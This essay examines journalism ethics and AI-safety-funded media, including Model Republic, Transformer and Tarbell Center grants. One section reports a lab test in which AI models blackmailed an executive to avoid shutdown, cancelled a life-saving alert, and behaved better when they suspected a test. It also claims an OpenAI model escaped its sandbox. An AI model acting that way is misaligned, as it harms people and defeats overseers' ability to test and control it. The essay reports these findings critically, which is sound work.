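The Society of Professional Journalists (SPJ), an American association, adopted its first code of ethics in 1926. Under its 2014 code, journalists should verify information before releasing it, use original sources where possible, and give people they criticise a chance to respond. They should also deny donors and advertisers favoured treatment, disclose conflicts of interest they can't avoid, label advocacy, and correct mistakes promptly and prominently. SPJ's members approved a revised code in October 2026, with 93% voting in favour. It keeps the four main principles: seek truth and report it, minimise harm, act independently, and be accountable and transparent. The code is voluntary and does not define who counts as a journalist, according to the SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026).

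The revisers partly had online creators in mind. In CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026), SPJ's then-president, Chris Vaccaro, says the code could apply to anybody who makes content for a large audience. Liz Kelly Nelson, whose organisation supports independent creators, doubts that it is still relevant, because audiences have left institutional media they don't trust. But viewers who distrust newspapers still need some way to judge a YouTuber, and fact-checking is just as useful to them on YouTube.

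Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel, who wrote *The Elements of Journalism*, a standard textbook, argue in *The Essence of Journalism Is a Discipline of Verification* that the discipline of checking what happened separates journalism from propaganda and entertainment. They say "objectivity" originally described a method, a consistent and open way of testing information that journalists needed because they had biases. Their rules include never deceiving the audience, being open about methods and motives, and relying on one's own reporting.

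### Independence, neutrality and accuracy

Editorial independence is journalists' freedom to choose, report and publish stories without direction from funders, owners or sources. It differs from neutrality, which means taking no side, and from accuracy, which means getting the facts right. A work can have any of the three without the others, although people often confuse them.

Accuracy, independence and neutrality are separate qualities. ControlAI's count of the lawmakers who support its campaign may be exactly right, even though ControlAI is not independent of that campaign. Natasha Lennard took a side in The Intercept when she called executives' talk of extinction convenient for them, but she could do that and still be fully independent of those executives. A reporter with no stake in AI can copy a wrong figure from a press release and report it in a neutral tone.

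Kovach and Rosenstiel think independence is the one quality that journalists can't do without, even if they write opinion columns. In an excerpt published by Nieman Reports, they describe it as independence "from faction" and say a journalist may hold opinions as long as those opinions rest on more than personal belief. They are much harder on journalists who pick sources to voice the journalist's own view and then write the story in a neutral style, which they call a form of deception.

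An outlet can also be independent of one party but not another. A newsroom run by an AI safety group may have no obligations to AI companies but still be unable to publish stories that embarrass the AI safety movement.

### Five questions for any outlet

These questions turn the principles into something a reader can apply:

- How do the makers know this, and have they shown enough for somebody else to check it?
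- Who could stop or change the work, and would the makers publish a true story that hurt their own cause?
- Did the people they criticise get a chance to answer, and does the audience hear the best evidence on the other side?
- When the makers get something wrong, do they correct it where the audience will notice?
- Can the audience easily find out who made the work, who paid for it and what they want?

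The makers' opinions matter only if they affect one of the answers. Few outlets do equally well on all five questions, so the answers usually describe an outlet rather than settle whether it is journalism.

### A careers organisation and a campaign group

80,000 Hours checks its videos fairly well. Its video team cites researchers, gets feedback on scripts from outside volunteers, and asks technical advisers to sign off before a launch. Some commenters on the MechaHitler film thought it was too hard on Elon Musk and others thought it was too soft, which is mildly encouraging but doesn't show that the film was fair.

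The team does less well on independence. It looks for stories it can use to make technical points it already considers important. A news reporter might also start from Grok's MechaHitler episode, but should be prepared to conclude that it was a trivial bug with no wider lesson. An *AI in Context* film with that conclusion would serve little purpose for 80,000 Hours. The channel is advocacy that uses some of journalism's methods, though the viewer who praised its research may still have been right.

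ControlAI's podcast is an easier case. Its first episode featured the group's own founder, so it could hardly be independent of its subject, but listeners can see whose podcast it is and allow for that. Reporters may also find it useful, since campaigners who talk at length on the record commit themselves to positions that others can quote back to them.

### Model Republic

Model Republic publishes investigations of the AI industry's political spending and paid publicity. The Midas Project, a campaign group that investigates AI companies, runs the publication, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026).

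Its reporters show their evidence in unusual detail. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston (2026) examined a site that had attacked critics of the industry. He ran all 94 of its articles through a detector of AI-written text and gave readers a web address where they could open the site's story database. He called his account of how the site works a "best guess".

The evidence about who paid for the site is weaker than the evidence about how it works. According to Johnston's headline, "OpenAI's super PAC" appears to be funding it. He infers this from shared talking points and a public relations firm's client list, which includes a consulting firm close to the super PAC. The list shows a business relationship, but not who paid for the articles. "OpenAI's super PAC" is also a loose description, since by Johnston's own account the super PAC's main donors are OpenAI's president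 and a venture capital firm that invests in the company. Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, called the links to OpenAI circumstantial and asked the company for comment. Johnston's article doesn't mention any request for comment to OpenAI, the super PAC or the public relations firm.

A later investigation, by Philip Dowdell for Model Republic in November 2026, was more careful. It covered influencers who had probably taken money to promote articles. Dowdell noted that the marketing firm involved declined to comment and that three websites did not reply, and he published his data. He also reported that three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety line, which makes it harder to explain the promotion as an industry campaign.

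The record on disclosure is mixed. Johnston told readers only near the end of the article that an anonymous account from what he considers the same political network had targeted him. One reader complained that Model Republic's "about" page named no author, and said the site should explain who its writers are and who funds it. Visitors can find its connection to the Midas Project because the site links to the project's social media accounts.

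Model Republic isn't independent of the campaign to restrain AI companies, though it appears to be independent of the companies themselves. Sabine Hossenfelder's claim that a lobbying firm offered her money for a video about AI destroying humanity would be a good test of its independence from the campaign. Tracing the offer would take much the same skills as tracing the industry's influencers, and an investigation that led to an AI safety donor would be strong evidence of independence. Until Model Republic publishes an investigation like that, readers have more reason to trust the documents it finds than its choice of targets.

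### Transformer

Transformer covers AI for decision-makers. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) states the publication's core views, that there is a real chance AI will soon reshape society and that this could pose large risks. It also names Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, and its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists the Future of Life Institute among Tarbell's donors in 2024, so a group that campaigns on AI policy has given money to the publisher of a news outlet that covers it.

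Transformer's rules do well on most of the five questions. Funders take no part in choosing or reviewing stories. This matches a norm described by GIJN, an international network of investigative newsrooms, that donors should not see drafts before publication. Reporters share criticism with its targets before publication. Editors mark corrections and repeat serious ones in the next newsletter. Staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover.

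Transformer's disclosure rules cover romantic and financial ties but explicitly exclude friendships. This gap matters because many researchers, donors and campaigners in the field share workspaces and go to the same parties, and a friendship could sway a reporter more than a few hundred dollars of stock.

An outlet's articles are better evidence than its rules, which are only promises. Transformer's account of Plz Don't Kill Us, a bootcamp for creators, was unflattering about the fellows' reach and the narrow range of views in their videos, and was probably unwelcome to the movement's donors. This coverage makes Transformer the closest of these four outlets to journalism in Kovach and Rosenstiel's sense, although a story that seriously damaged Coefficient Giving would be a harder test.

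### What critics say the *AI 2027* film left out

Careful methods reduce mistakes but don't rule them out. People can also judge a film's accuracy without deciding what kind of outlet made it. One critic of the *AI 2027* film thought it left out several caveats that any discussion of the scenario should include prominently.

The most basic is that the forecast depends on its authors' intuitions, so people who don't share or trust those intuitions have little reason to accept it. The authors did build a statistical model, but other critics argue that its assumptions largely determine the answer, whatever data go in. A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose the length of task that an AI can handle keeps doubling. The first doubling takes five months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for any number of doublings, however large, is then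 less than

5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

On that assumption, AI passes every possible threshold in just over four years, whether it starts with tasks that take a minute or an hour. The data barely affect the result, which depends mainly on the assumption that doublings keep getting faster. The forecasters have to choose that assumption largely by judgement.

Critics also doubted the measurements behind the forecast. METR, a group that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, called it "misguided" to predict future AI from METR's graph of these estimates. Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University, thought the graph's errors were too serious for anyone to draw meaningful conclusions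 from it.

Finally, the critic thought the film implied that most experts agreed with the scenario. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% considered it unlikely or very unlikely that existing approaches would lead to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking. In a late-2023 survey, AI researchers' median date for such systems was 20 to 90 years after the scenario's. (The range is so wide because the answer depended on whether the survey asked about machines outperforming people at every task or about the automation of every job.)

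Progress since then has supported the scenario more than its critics. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on its newer, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. People who extended the graph in 2025 predicted this progress better than people who dismissed it, and the experts' later dates have become harder to defend.

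METR's results don't settle the whole dispute, because its tasks are largely software tasks. Most of the scenario's decisive events, in which AI takes over AI research and escapes human control, are set in 2027 or later, and fast progress in programming is only weak evidence about whether AI systems would turn against people.

It also doesn't answer the complaint about the film. Viewers in July 2025 needed to know that the dates were a judgement many experts rejected, even if that judgement turns out to be right. The film runs for about 32 minutes, which is long enough to include a caveat, but the average view lasted only nine minutes, so a caveat near the end would have reached few people. The team's third film partly answers the criticism by including interviews with people who disagree about its scenario.

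### From a laboratory test to a video title

A headline or video title has much less room for conditions than a half-hour film. For the 2025 paper *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic researchers tested 16 models from several companies in an invented scenario. Each model handled email for a fictional company and learned from it that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers deliberately left the model few ways other than blackmail to avoid being replaced. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

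The 96% therefore comes from repeated runs of one scenario designed to elicit blackmail. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, the blackmail stopped. They also reported seeing no such behaviour in real use.

VentureBeat, an American technology site, put an "up to 96% blackmail rate" in its headline. The number is correct, but "rate" sounds like how often AI assistants blackmail people at work. The headline left out that the company was fictional, that the researchers had narrowed the model's options, and that the behaviour depended on a threat or a conflict.

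The title of Drew Spartz's video about the research left out more. The word "murder" refers to a different test in the same paper, in which an executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen and the model could cancel the alert that would have brought help. Most of the models canceled it in at least some runs. The researchers called this scenario extremely contrived.

Many more people see a title than watch the video, so most would miss any explanation of this that Spartz gives in it. If 5% of the people shown the video clicked on it, its 10 million views mean that YouTube also showed the title about 190 million times to people who did not. Under SPJ's 2014 code, journalists should take special care not to oversimplify when they promote or summarise a story, which covers titles. The 2026 draft, quoted in The Free Speech Center's *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary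 ethics code* (2026), added that the medium does not excuse inaccuracy. Even a 15-second clip is long enough to explain that several leading models usually chose blackmail in an invented scenario designed to elicit it.

Leaving out conditions can also understate the danger. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 first considered whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. This suggests models may behave better when they suspect a test, so reassuring test results deserve some skepticism too. The statement about real use is also out of date, and anyone retelling the experiment now should mention that an OpenAI model has since escaped its sandbox and hacked other systems.

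### The case for and against advocacy journalism

Some of the best American reporting came from people with a cause. Ida B. Wells campaigned against lynching in the 1890s and took many of her figures from white-owned newspapers so that opponents could not easily dismiss them. Ida Tarbell, the Tarbell Center's namesake, had a grievance against Standard Oil, which had hurt her father's business. Her history of the company still carried weight because she built it on court records and other documents.

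People with a cause will also do work that few newsrooms would pay for. Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts, most of them unrelated to AI, whose links passed through the same tracking address. Readers can also allow for a declared bias, such as Transformer's, more easily than for one hidden behind a neutral style.

The main objection is that an outlet can check every sentence and still mislead its readers by investigating only one side, because readers never see the stories it chose not to pursue. Corrections don't help, since no individual article contains an error.

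Anyone who accepts the case for advocacy journalism also has to accept it for causes they dislike. CJR's *Inside Restoration News, a Political Nonprofit’s ‘Newsroom’* (2026) describes a site that calls itself the news source for the "America First movement". Restoration of America, a right-wing nonprofit that raised more than $75 million in 2024, funds the site directly and spends much of its money on political projects. If a campaign group can run an honest newsroom covering AI companies, a conservative group can run one covering schools or the military. Readers would have to judge both by how they check facts, correct errors and disclose their interests.

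Other journalists can also lose sources. Someone who answers a reporter's questions and later learns that the reporter works for a campaign may refuse the next interview request, even from an ordinary newspaper. Campaign groups can avoid much of this by saying who they are in the first email.

Investigations are the easiest kind of advocacy journalism to defend, because readers can check a court record or a tracking link without trusting the person who found it. Explanations and forecasts are harder to check. A viewer new to the subject relies on the makers of a film about superintelligence to mention the best evidence against the film's argument, and advocates have a reason to leave that evidence out.

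## Newsroom reporting funded by AI safety donors

AI safety donors also fund reporting that other organisations edit and publish. The best-documented channel for this money is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022. It pays reporters at outlets such as TIME, Bloomberg and NBC News, and it publishes *Transformer*. Someone who reads one of these reporters on NBC's website is reading work edited by NBC, but may not know that donors with strong views on AI policy paid the reporter's salary.

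### What Tarbell pays for

The Tarbell Center's fellowship lasts a year, according to its page for applicants, *Fellowship*. Fellows start with three months of full-time training, including guest lectures, graded assignments and a week of workshops. They then work in a newsroom for nine months, sometimes extended by a year. Salaries run from $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for people with at least seven years' experience.

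Tarbell also gives smaller grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for individual stories, according to *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026). Freelancers and staff reporters anywhere in the world can apply, and the money can pay for their time.

In October 2026, Tarbell announced that it would also fund whole teams, pledging at least $10 million by the end of 2027 for investigative units, new outlets, series and AI desks at existing outlets (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). Newsrooms can apply until 11 December. Most grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, though a few could run into the millions (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). Abu-Fadel puts Tarbell's earlier giving at about $400,000 over four years. That figure presumably excludes fellows' salaries, since even 16 fellows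 on the current minimum salary would cost $1.2 million a year.

Both of the first grants went to projects at NPR. *Machine Gods*, a video show about AI, received $480,000. Its hosts are Kevin Roose, formerly of *The New York Times*, and Casey Newton, who founded the technology newsletter *Platformer*; they previously hosted the podcast *Hard Fork*. The show started in October and comes out twice a week, and NPR (2026) plans a radio version for early 2027. Tani reported that the other grant, of $250,000, will help NPR's Power and Influence team expand its coverage of how AI intersects with politics and money. That amount would pay two or three reporters for a year at the salaries Tarbell pays its fellows.

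### Who pays Tarbell

Trace, a database of AI safety grants on the funding site Manifund, records almost $26 million in grants to Tarbell between 2022 and autumn 2026.

| Donor | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 0.6% |
| Seven others | $39,193 | 0.2% |

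The EA Infrastructure Fund supports projects connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Many people in the movement consider AI one of the greatest dangers facing humanity.

Coefficient Giving and Tallinn together account for 97% of the money. Tallinn and Coefficient Giving's Dustin Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic, so both have had a financial interest in the company. A damaging story about OpenAI could help Anthropic, even if the reporter didn't intend it to.

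Depending so heavily on one donor is also risky, because Coefficient Giving could shut down most of Tarbell's work by not renewing its grants. Marcus Abramovitch, who helped rank AI safety channels by cost-effectiveness, gave Tarbell $7,500 but objected to how hard it was trying to raise money from donors other than Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy). He thought charities in the effective altruism community shouldn't compete for donations in this way. That may be good advice for a research charity, but an organisation that funds journalism needs enough donors to keep going if one of them dislikes its reporting and leaves.

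### The NBC story about OpenAI

In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticised the company. One subpoena went to Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, the group behind Model Republic. According to Futurism, Johnston said OpenAI wanted to know about every former employee and congressional office the group had talked to. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the youth group Encode, accused the company of intimidation. Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described the subpoenas as routine fact-finding.

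That October, NBC News published a story by a Tarbell fellow about OpenAI's legal pressure on at least seven nonprofits. The story mentioned the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI complained privately to NBC that Tarbell had paid the reporter and that the institute helped fund Tarbell, according to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025). NBC quietly added a disclosure of the connection to the article.

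OpenAI had a good point about disclosure. Readers who saw the first version didn't know that a group in the story had given money to the organisation paying the reporter, and many would never have seen the note added later. But the complaint didn't show that anything in the story was wrong. Tani reports that OpenAI was frustrated with who had paid for the reporting rather than the reporting itself. Calvin had described the subpoenas publicly, and Kwon defended rather than denied them.

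The Future of Life Institute also supplied only a small part of Tarbell's income. Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025) describes a $150,000 grant for Tarbell's reporting grants, not its fellowships. The grant still helped Tarbell as a whole, since money from one donor can free up money from another. The bigger connection was through Tarbell's largest donor, Open Philanthropy, which had also funded the institute, according to Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. A disclosure that mentioned only the institute's donation to Tarbell would have left out this connection.

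The Examiner, a conservative publication, ran its article in November 2025, at about the time Tani began asking questions about Tarbell for the news site Semafor. The Examiner argued that technology donors were paying to put reporters in major newsrooms, and that these reporters then amplified the donors' worries. Tani noted the timing but gave no evidence that OpenAI was involved in the article. OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor on the fellowship or its complaint.

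Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, said it was telling that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. That is a fair response to an attack on the story's facts but not to a request for disclosure, and NBC evidently thought the request reasonable enough to grant.

Semafor itself had taken a Tarbell fellow earlier in 2025, but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani disclosed this in the article but didn't explain why the placement ended.

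Many newsrooms have been slow to write rules for such cases. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that in 2015 only four in ten nonprofit newsrooms had written policies on disclosing their funders, and a third had guidelines about what money they would accept. Its 2023 survey drew responses from 431 news organisations and 129 funders, according to Lenfest Institute's *Philanthropy's growing role in American journalism* (2023). NORC's *Journalism and Philanthropy* (2023) concluded that more news organisations still needed written policies on donors and conflicts of interest.

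According to Abu-Fadel, Tarbell now names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks the newsrooms it supports to disclose its help. Newsrooms can still decline. A simple remedy would be to require, as a condition of funding, a disclosure near the top of any article that mentions one of Tarbell's donors.

### Where the firewalls stand

Crosson describes two firewalls, or rules that keep funders out of editorial decisions. One separates donors from Tarbell's work, and the other separates Tarbell from the newsrooms it pays for. Coefficient Giving also says it is not involved in coverage decisions. People familiar with the placements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media told Semafor that fellows answer to the outlets' own editors. Neither Semafor nor the Examiner reported any case of Tarbell or a donor ordering, changing or blocking a story.

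That is some evidence that the firewalls work, at least against direct orders from funders. But media scholars distinguish control over day-to-day reporting, which a firewall protects, from control over where a newsroom's money and staff go. Tarbell necessarily affects where they go whenever it pays for a reporter on one subject rather than another.

Newspapers have long used similar rules to keep advertisers away from reporters. *Examining the Journalism Philanthropy Model* (Lincoln, 2025), a research review, cites a study which found that this separation is harder to maintain with foundations. One reason is that an advertiser mostly wants to sell products to a newspaper's readers and may not care what the articles are about, while a foundation pays for journalism because of the effects the articles might have.

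*The Case for Journalism on AI*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argues for funding AI journalism partly by citing the effects of particular articles. For example, it credits Euractiv's coverage of the European Union's AI Act with helping policymakers see why the law should cover general-purpose models. Accurate, unslanted reporting can have that effect, but a donor who hopes for such results has a reason to prefer subjects where legislators are about to act.

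### Which subjects get reporters

The most detailed evidence on how donors shape journalism without giving orders comes from international affairs reporting rather than AI coverage. *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (Scott, Bunce and Wright, 2019) examines nonprofit international news outlets, most of which depend on foundations to some extent. It draws on 74 interviews from 2017 with people from ten foundations, nine organisations that pass foundation money on to journalists, and 13 news outlets.

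The foundations generally did not try to influence what journalists wrote. Many wanted social change and needed journalism that audiences would believe, so interfering would have defeated the purpose. Tom Rosenstiel, co-author of *The Elements of Journalism*, made the same argument in a comment published by infonews.ca, asking what the point would be of funding a newsroom that nobody believes.

The money still changed the coverage. The foundations rarely paid for a newsroom's general costs and preferred to fund projects on a theme. With a grant for "global health", for example, the foundation could claim that it was advancing its cause, and the journalists could claim that they still chose their own stories. Outlets then framed more events in terms of the funded themes and gave less attention to other subjects. Modern slavery, land rights, global health and development got the most support,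 while humanitarian assistance and press freedom got less. Outlets also published less breaking news and more long explanatory articles, partly because journalists thought these would have more impact.

Tarbell is similar to the organisations in the study that passed money on, but it publishes its priorities, while most of the foundations avoided open calls for proposals. A foundation representative explained that as soon as they said they wanted something, "suddenly everyone else wants to do it too". Publishing them is fairer to newsrooms without contacts among donors and lets critics see what Tarbell wants to fund, but it also gives editors a reason to propose whatever is on the list.

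The new fund's list of subjects includes leading AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance, AI policy, incidents, basic explainers, AI's "transformative potential", China and jobs. Copyright, racial bias and the environmental effects of data centres aren't on the list, although a newsroom might be able to fit some of these under another heading. An editor who wants one reporter on AI lobbying and another on data centres' use of water, but can't afford either, will probably apply for money for the lobbying reporter. The paper will then publish more about lobbying and less about water than it would have if the money had come without a subject attached, even if the funder never interferes in editorial decisions.

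Tarbell was more explicit about the stories it wanted on an earlier fundraising page for the smaller grants. It expressed particular interest in harms from AI, including racial bias, deepfakes and dangers to biosecurity, and in investigations of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Adding AI's transformative potential to the list gives newsrooms more room to propose stories about benefits.

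Foundations commonly fund their own priorities. Carnegie Corporation, which has supported journalism for 60 years, says that, like most foundations, it mainly funds coverage related to its own programmes, such as education and voting rights. An objection to Tarbell based only on its favouring certain subjects would also apply to much of American nonprofit journalism.

Scott and colleagues' findings may also apply less strongly to Tarbell's partners. Most of the outlets they studied would probably not have survived without foundations, whereas Bloomberg would survive without a fellow. The researchers expect weaker effects in newsrooms that depend less on foundation money. They also relied mostly on what people told them in a single year, so they can't show how any newsroom's coverage changed after a grant.

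### Who gets the money

Tarbell screens fellowship applicants with a test and an interview before newsrooms interview them. Editors can turn down candidates, but they can't choose someone Tarbell has rejected.

Tarbell says it selects people for journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not for their ideology. Even if it judges every application fairly, where it advertises affects who applies. *Tarbell Fellowship 2024 applications open AI journalism*, a call posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, presented journalism as a career neglected by people interested in reducing risks from advanced AI. It added that journalists could "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". People who think those risks are overblown are less likely to read that forum, or to feel invited by the post.

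Training could also influence fellows' reporting. Before they reach a newsroom, they spend three months learning from speakers and readings that Tarbell chose. This may make them better reporters, but it may also lead them to consider the same questions important and call the same experts.

*Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell*, by a member of its staff, explains why Tarbell doesn't just hire people convinced of extinction risk. The writer says Tarbell often funds reporting its staff disagree with, partly because the staff are probably wrong about some things. The writer adds that if Tarbell put such people in every newsroom and had them all write about superintelligence, critics would accuse it of manipulating journalism, "and they'd be right". The writer also thinks editors are far more interested in stories about ordinary AI topics.

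This is unusually candid, and it counts against the idea that Tarbell is secretly placing activists. But the writer also warns that such manipulation would damage "the entire cause of AI x-risk reduction" (x-risk means existential risk). So at least one person at Tarbell sees the organization as connected to a cause, and supports its restraint partly because slanted journalism would hurt that cause.

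Funders can predict even better what kind of coverage established journalists will produce. *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026) describes the hosts' approach, which they call "AI realism". They contrast it with the views of sceptics such as Gary Marcus and Emily Bender, and of "accelerationists" who want the government to spread AI as fast as possible. They say they have "always resisted being doomer journalists", but will take AI company employees' warnings about catastrophe seriously. For the second episode, they invited two safety researchers to tell their side of their recent firing by OpenAI.

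Tarbell's donors would probably like much of that approach, but that doesn't mean the grant produced it. Roose and Newton were prominent technology journalists with a long public record before Tarbell funded the show. Newton had also worked with Tarbell through *Platformer*, and Roose told Semafor that Tarbell had not interfered in editorial decisions. But a funder can spread a viewpoint without interfering, by supporting people who already hold it, and a rule about editorial decisions doesn't affect whom the funder chooses to support.

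### What reporters avoid and editors cut

Once a fellow is in a newsroom, a firewall can stop a donor from demanding a story or asking to see a draft, but the fellow still knows who pays and may hope for an extension or a reporting grant later. Scott and colleagues cite a study of investigative outlets in Africa in which journalists worried that funders who disliked their approach would not renew their grants. The study's author called this "passive editorial interference" because the funder doesn't have to do anything.

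Suppose a fellow receives two equally good tips on the same day, one about OpenAI and one about Coefficient Giving, and has time to pursue only one. The fellow might choose OpenAI for a good reason, because it is a much more important company, or to avoid upsetting the donors who fund the fellow's salary. Readers couldn't tell which reason led to the choice, and they would never hear about the other tip. There are stories to find about the donors. *Politico* has published a series of critical ones about Open Philanthropy, and Tani reports that they bothered the foundation enough for it to hire more political communications staff.

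Editors could have similar worries, and those at outlets that receive Tarbell's new grants will have more to lose if they annoy its donors. A newsroom that loses a fellow loses one reporter, often a junior one, but losing a $500,000 grant could mean closing a whole team.

NPR's Power and Influence team has Tarbell funding to cover AI's connections with politics, money and power, a subject that includes AI safety donors. If the team investigates the AI industry's super PACs but never the AI safety movement's political spending, listeners will have some reason to suspect that the funding influenced its coverage, though the industry might have spent more or behaved worse.

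Funding can also lead editors to be too gentle with the donors' opponents. An editor who has seen OpenAI complain to NBC might delay or cut a fellow's sound story about the company to avoid a similar dispute. The placement at Semafor may have ended because of such caution or because the fellow didn't suit the newsroom. Semafor gave no reason, so the ending isn't evidence for either explanation.

Newsrooms can reduce some of these pressures by guaranteeing a fellow's salary for the whole placement, having someone outside the funded team handle stories about Tarbell's donors, and accepting only grants they could afford to lose. Tarbell could reserve money for investigations of AI safety donors and let an outside panel award it. These steps wouldn't remove a reporter's private reluctance, but they would make an awkward story less risky to publish.

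### Checking the stories themselves

The Examiner's review of articles by the 2025 fellows is the nearest thing to a content analysis of Tarbell-funded journalism. It found that AI safety and regulation were among the most common topics, and that many of the fellows' angles were popular with AI safety advocates. It gave no counts and didn't compare the fellows with anyone else.

The missing comparison matters because many reporters with no connection to Tarbell were also covering the topics in the Examiner's examples in 2025. These topics include deepfakes, cheating, data security, the energy use of data centres and chatbots that might encourage self-harm. Some of them are also present-day harms that critics accuse the AI safety movement of neglecting, so they are poor evidence that donors have imposed the movement's priorities.

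The Examiner acknowledged that a handful of the fellows' stories were about benefits of AI. For example, the fellow at the *South China Morning Post* reported on a Chinese company whose research had become more efficient with AI. A few days later, the same fellow covered a study about the harm that flattering chatbots could do to mental health. The Examiner argued that negative headlines attract more readers and often suit effective altruists. Attracting readers is also a reason for newsrooms without any donors to publish negative stories about AI.

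Lincoln found few studies of how philanthropic funding affects news content in any field, and nobody appears to have published a systematic study of this kind on Tarbell.

Researchers could easily compare the fellows' articles with articles by other AI reporters at the same outlets during the same months. People who couldn't see the bylines would record each article's subject, the experts it quoted and the companies it criticised. If 10% of the other reporters' articles were about catastrophic risks, the researchers would need nearly 700 articles in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15% among the fellows. Sixteen fellows publishing one article a week for nine months would write about 620. Two years of fellows' articles would probably be enough, even though articles by the same person tend to be alike.

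A difference in subjects wouldn't show that the fellows' articles were inaccurate or unfair. It also wouldn't show which stories they or their editors decided not to pursue. Researchers could get some idea of those by comparing how often funded and unfunded AI reporters write critically about Coefficient Giving, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute.

### Why newsrooms accept the money

Newsrooms take fellows largely because they are short of money. About 3,200 local news publications in the United States have closed since 2005, according to Lincoln, and investigative reporting has always needed subsidies from more profitable kinds of journalism. NBC announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow started. The Examiner saw this as an advantage that donors had bought for their favourite subject. That is true, but cutting the fellow would not have saved the other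 jobs, because NBC wasn't paying the fellow's salary. Industry money is also available, including $10 million from OpenAI and Microsoft for AI projects in local news (Axios, *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project*, 2024).

Tani credits the fellows with legitimate scoops, including stories that were positive about AI and stories critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, wrote that its journalists had usually read his papers before interviewing him, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors than most journalists. Hobbhahn supports Tarbell and is a source for its reporters, so he isn't neutral, but he can tell whether an article gets his research right.

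The fellows' criticism of Anthropic suggests that they are not protecting the main donors' investments in the company. It is weaker evidence of their independence from the AI safety movement, since many people in the movement also think Anthropic is taking unacceptable risks.

It is also unclear how much of this reporting would have happened anyway. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews nonprofits for donors, recommended Tarbell but wasn't sure that AI journalism needed more investment, because he never had trouble finding technology reporting to read. Outlets like Bloomberg would certainly cover AI without fellows. A $500,000 grant to a small newsroom with no AI reporter would probably add more coverage.

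Tani concluded that editors might want to think twice before taking journalists paid by an outside group with a point of view, at a time when trust in the media is at a record low. But in a survey of American adults cited by Lincoln, people considered journalism funded by foundations much more trustworthy than journalism funded by advertising. The survey covered foundations in general, though, and people might answer differently about a foundation with a stake in the story.

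## Paid creators and media backed by AI companies

Creators who are paid for a post usually work without an editor and may be reading out someone else's words, whereas a donor-funded newsroom still has editors who can reject a story. Viewers of any paid post, whichever side paid for it, therefore need to know who paid, who wrote the message, and whether the creator disclosed this.

### Protect What's Human

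The Future of Life Institute launched its Protect What's Human advertisements in February 2026. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) said the campaign "could spend up to $8 million", beginning with a six- or seven-figure sum in each of five states: Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Other accounts soon left out the "up to". *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) called the campaign an "$8 million advertising blitz", and the Chinese essay on AI anxiety later gave $8 million as the amount spent. The institute may have spent that much by now, but its announcement implied a minimum of only about $500,000.

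In one 60-second advertisement, a narrator asks whether children will still grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents, and says that machines can't raise them. Another praises the hands that built America and ends with the words "Protect what's human, regulate AI". Megan Garcia, who sued Google and the chatbot company Character.ai after her son's suicide, endorsed the campaign. The passages Combs quotes don't mention extinction or superintelligence, although the institute had started a petition against superintelligence four months earlier. A viewer could agree with every word without realising how much more the sponsor wants, but the institute doesn't hide its wider aims and put its own name on the campaign.

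Hardin's announcement doesn't mention paying creators. The institute pays digital creators through a separate scheme, with planned spending of $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year. Unless the institute requires these creators to name their funder, viewers depend on each creator to disclose the funding.

### Build American AI's creators and its mailing list

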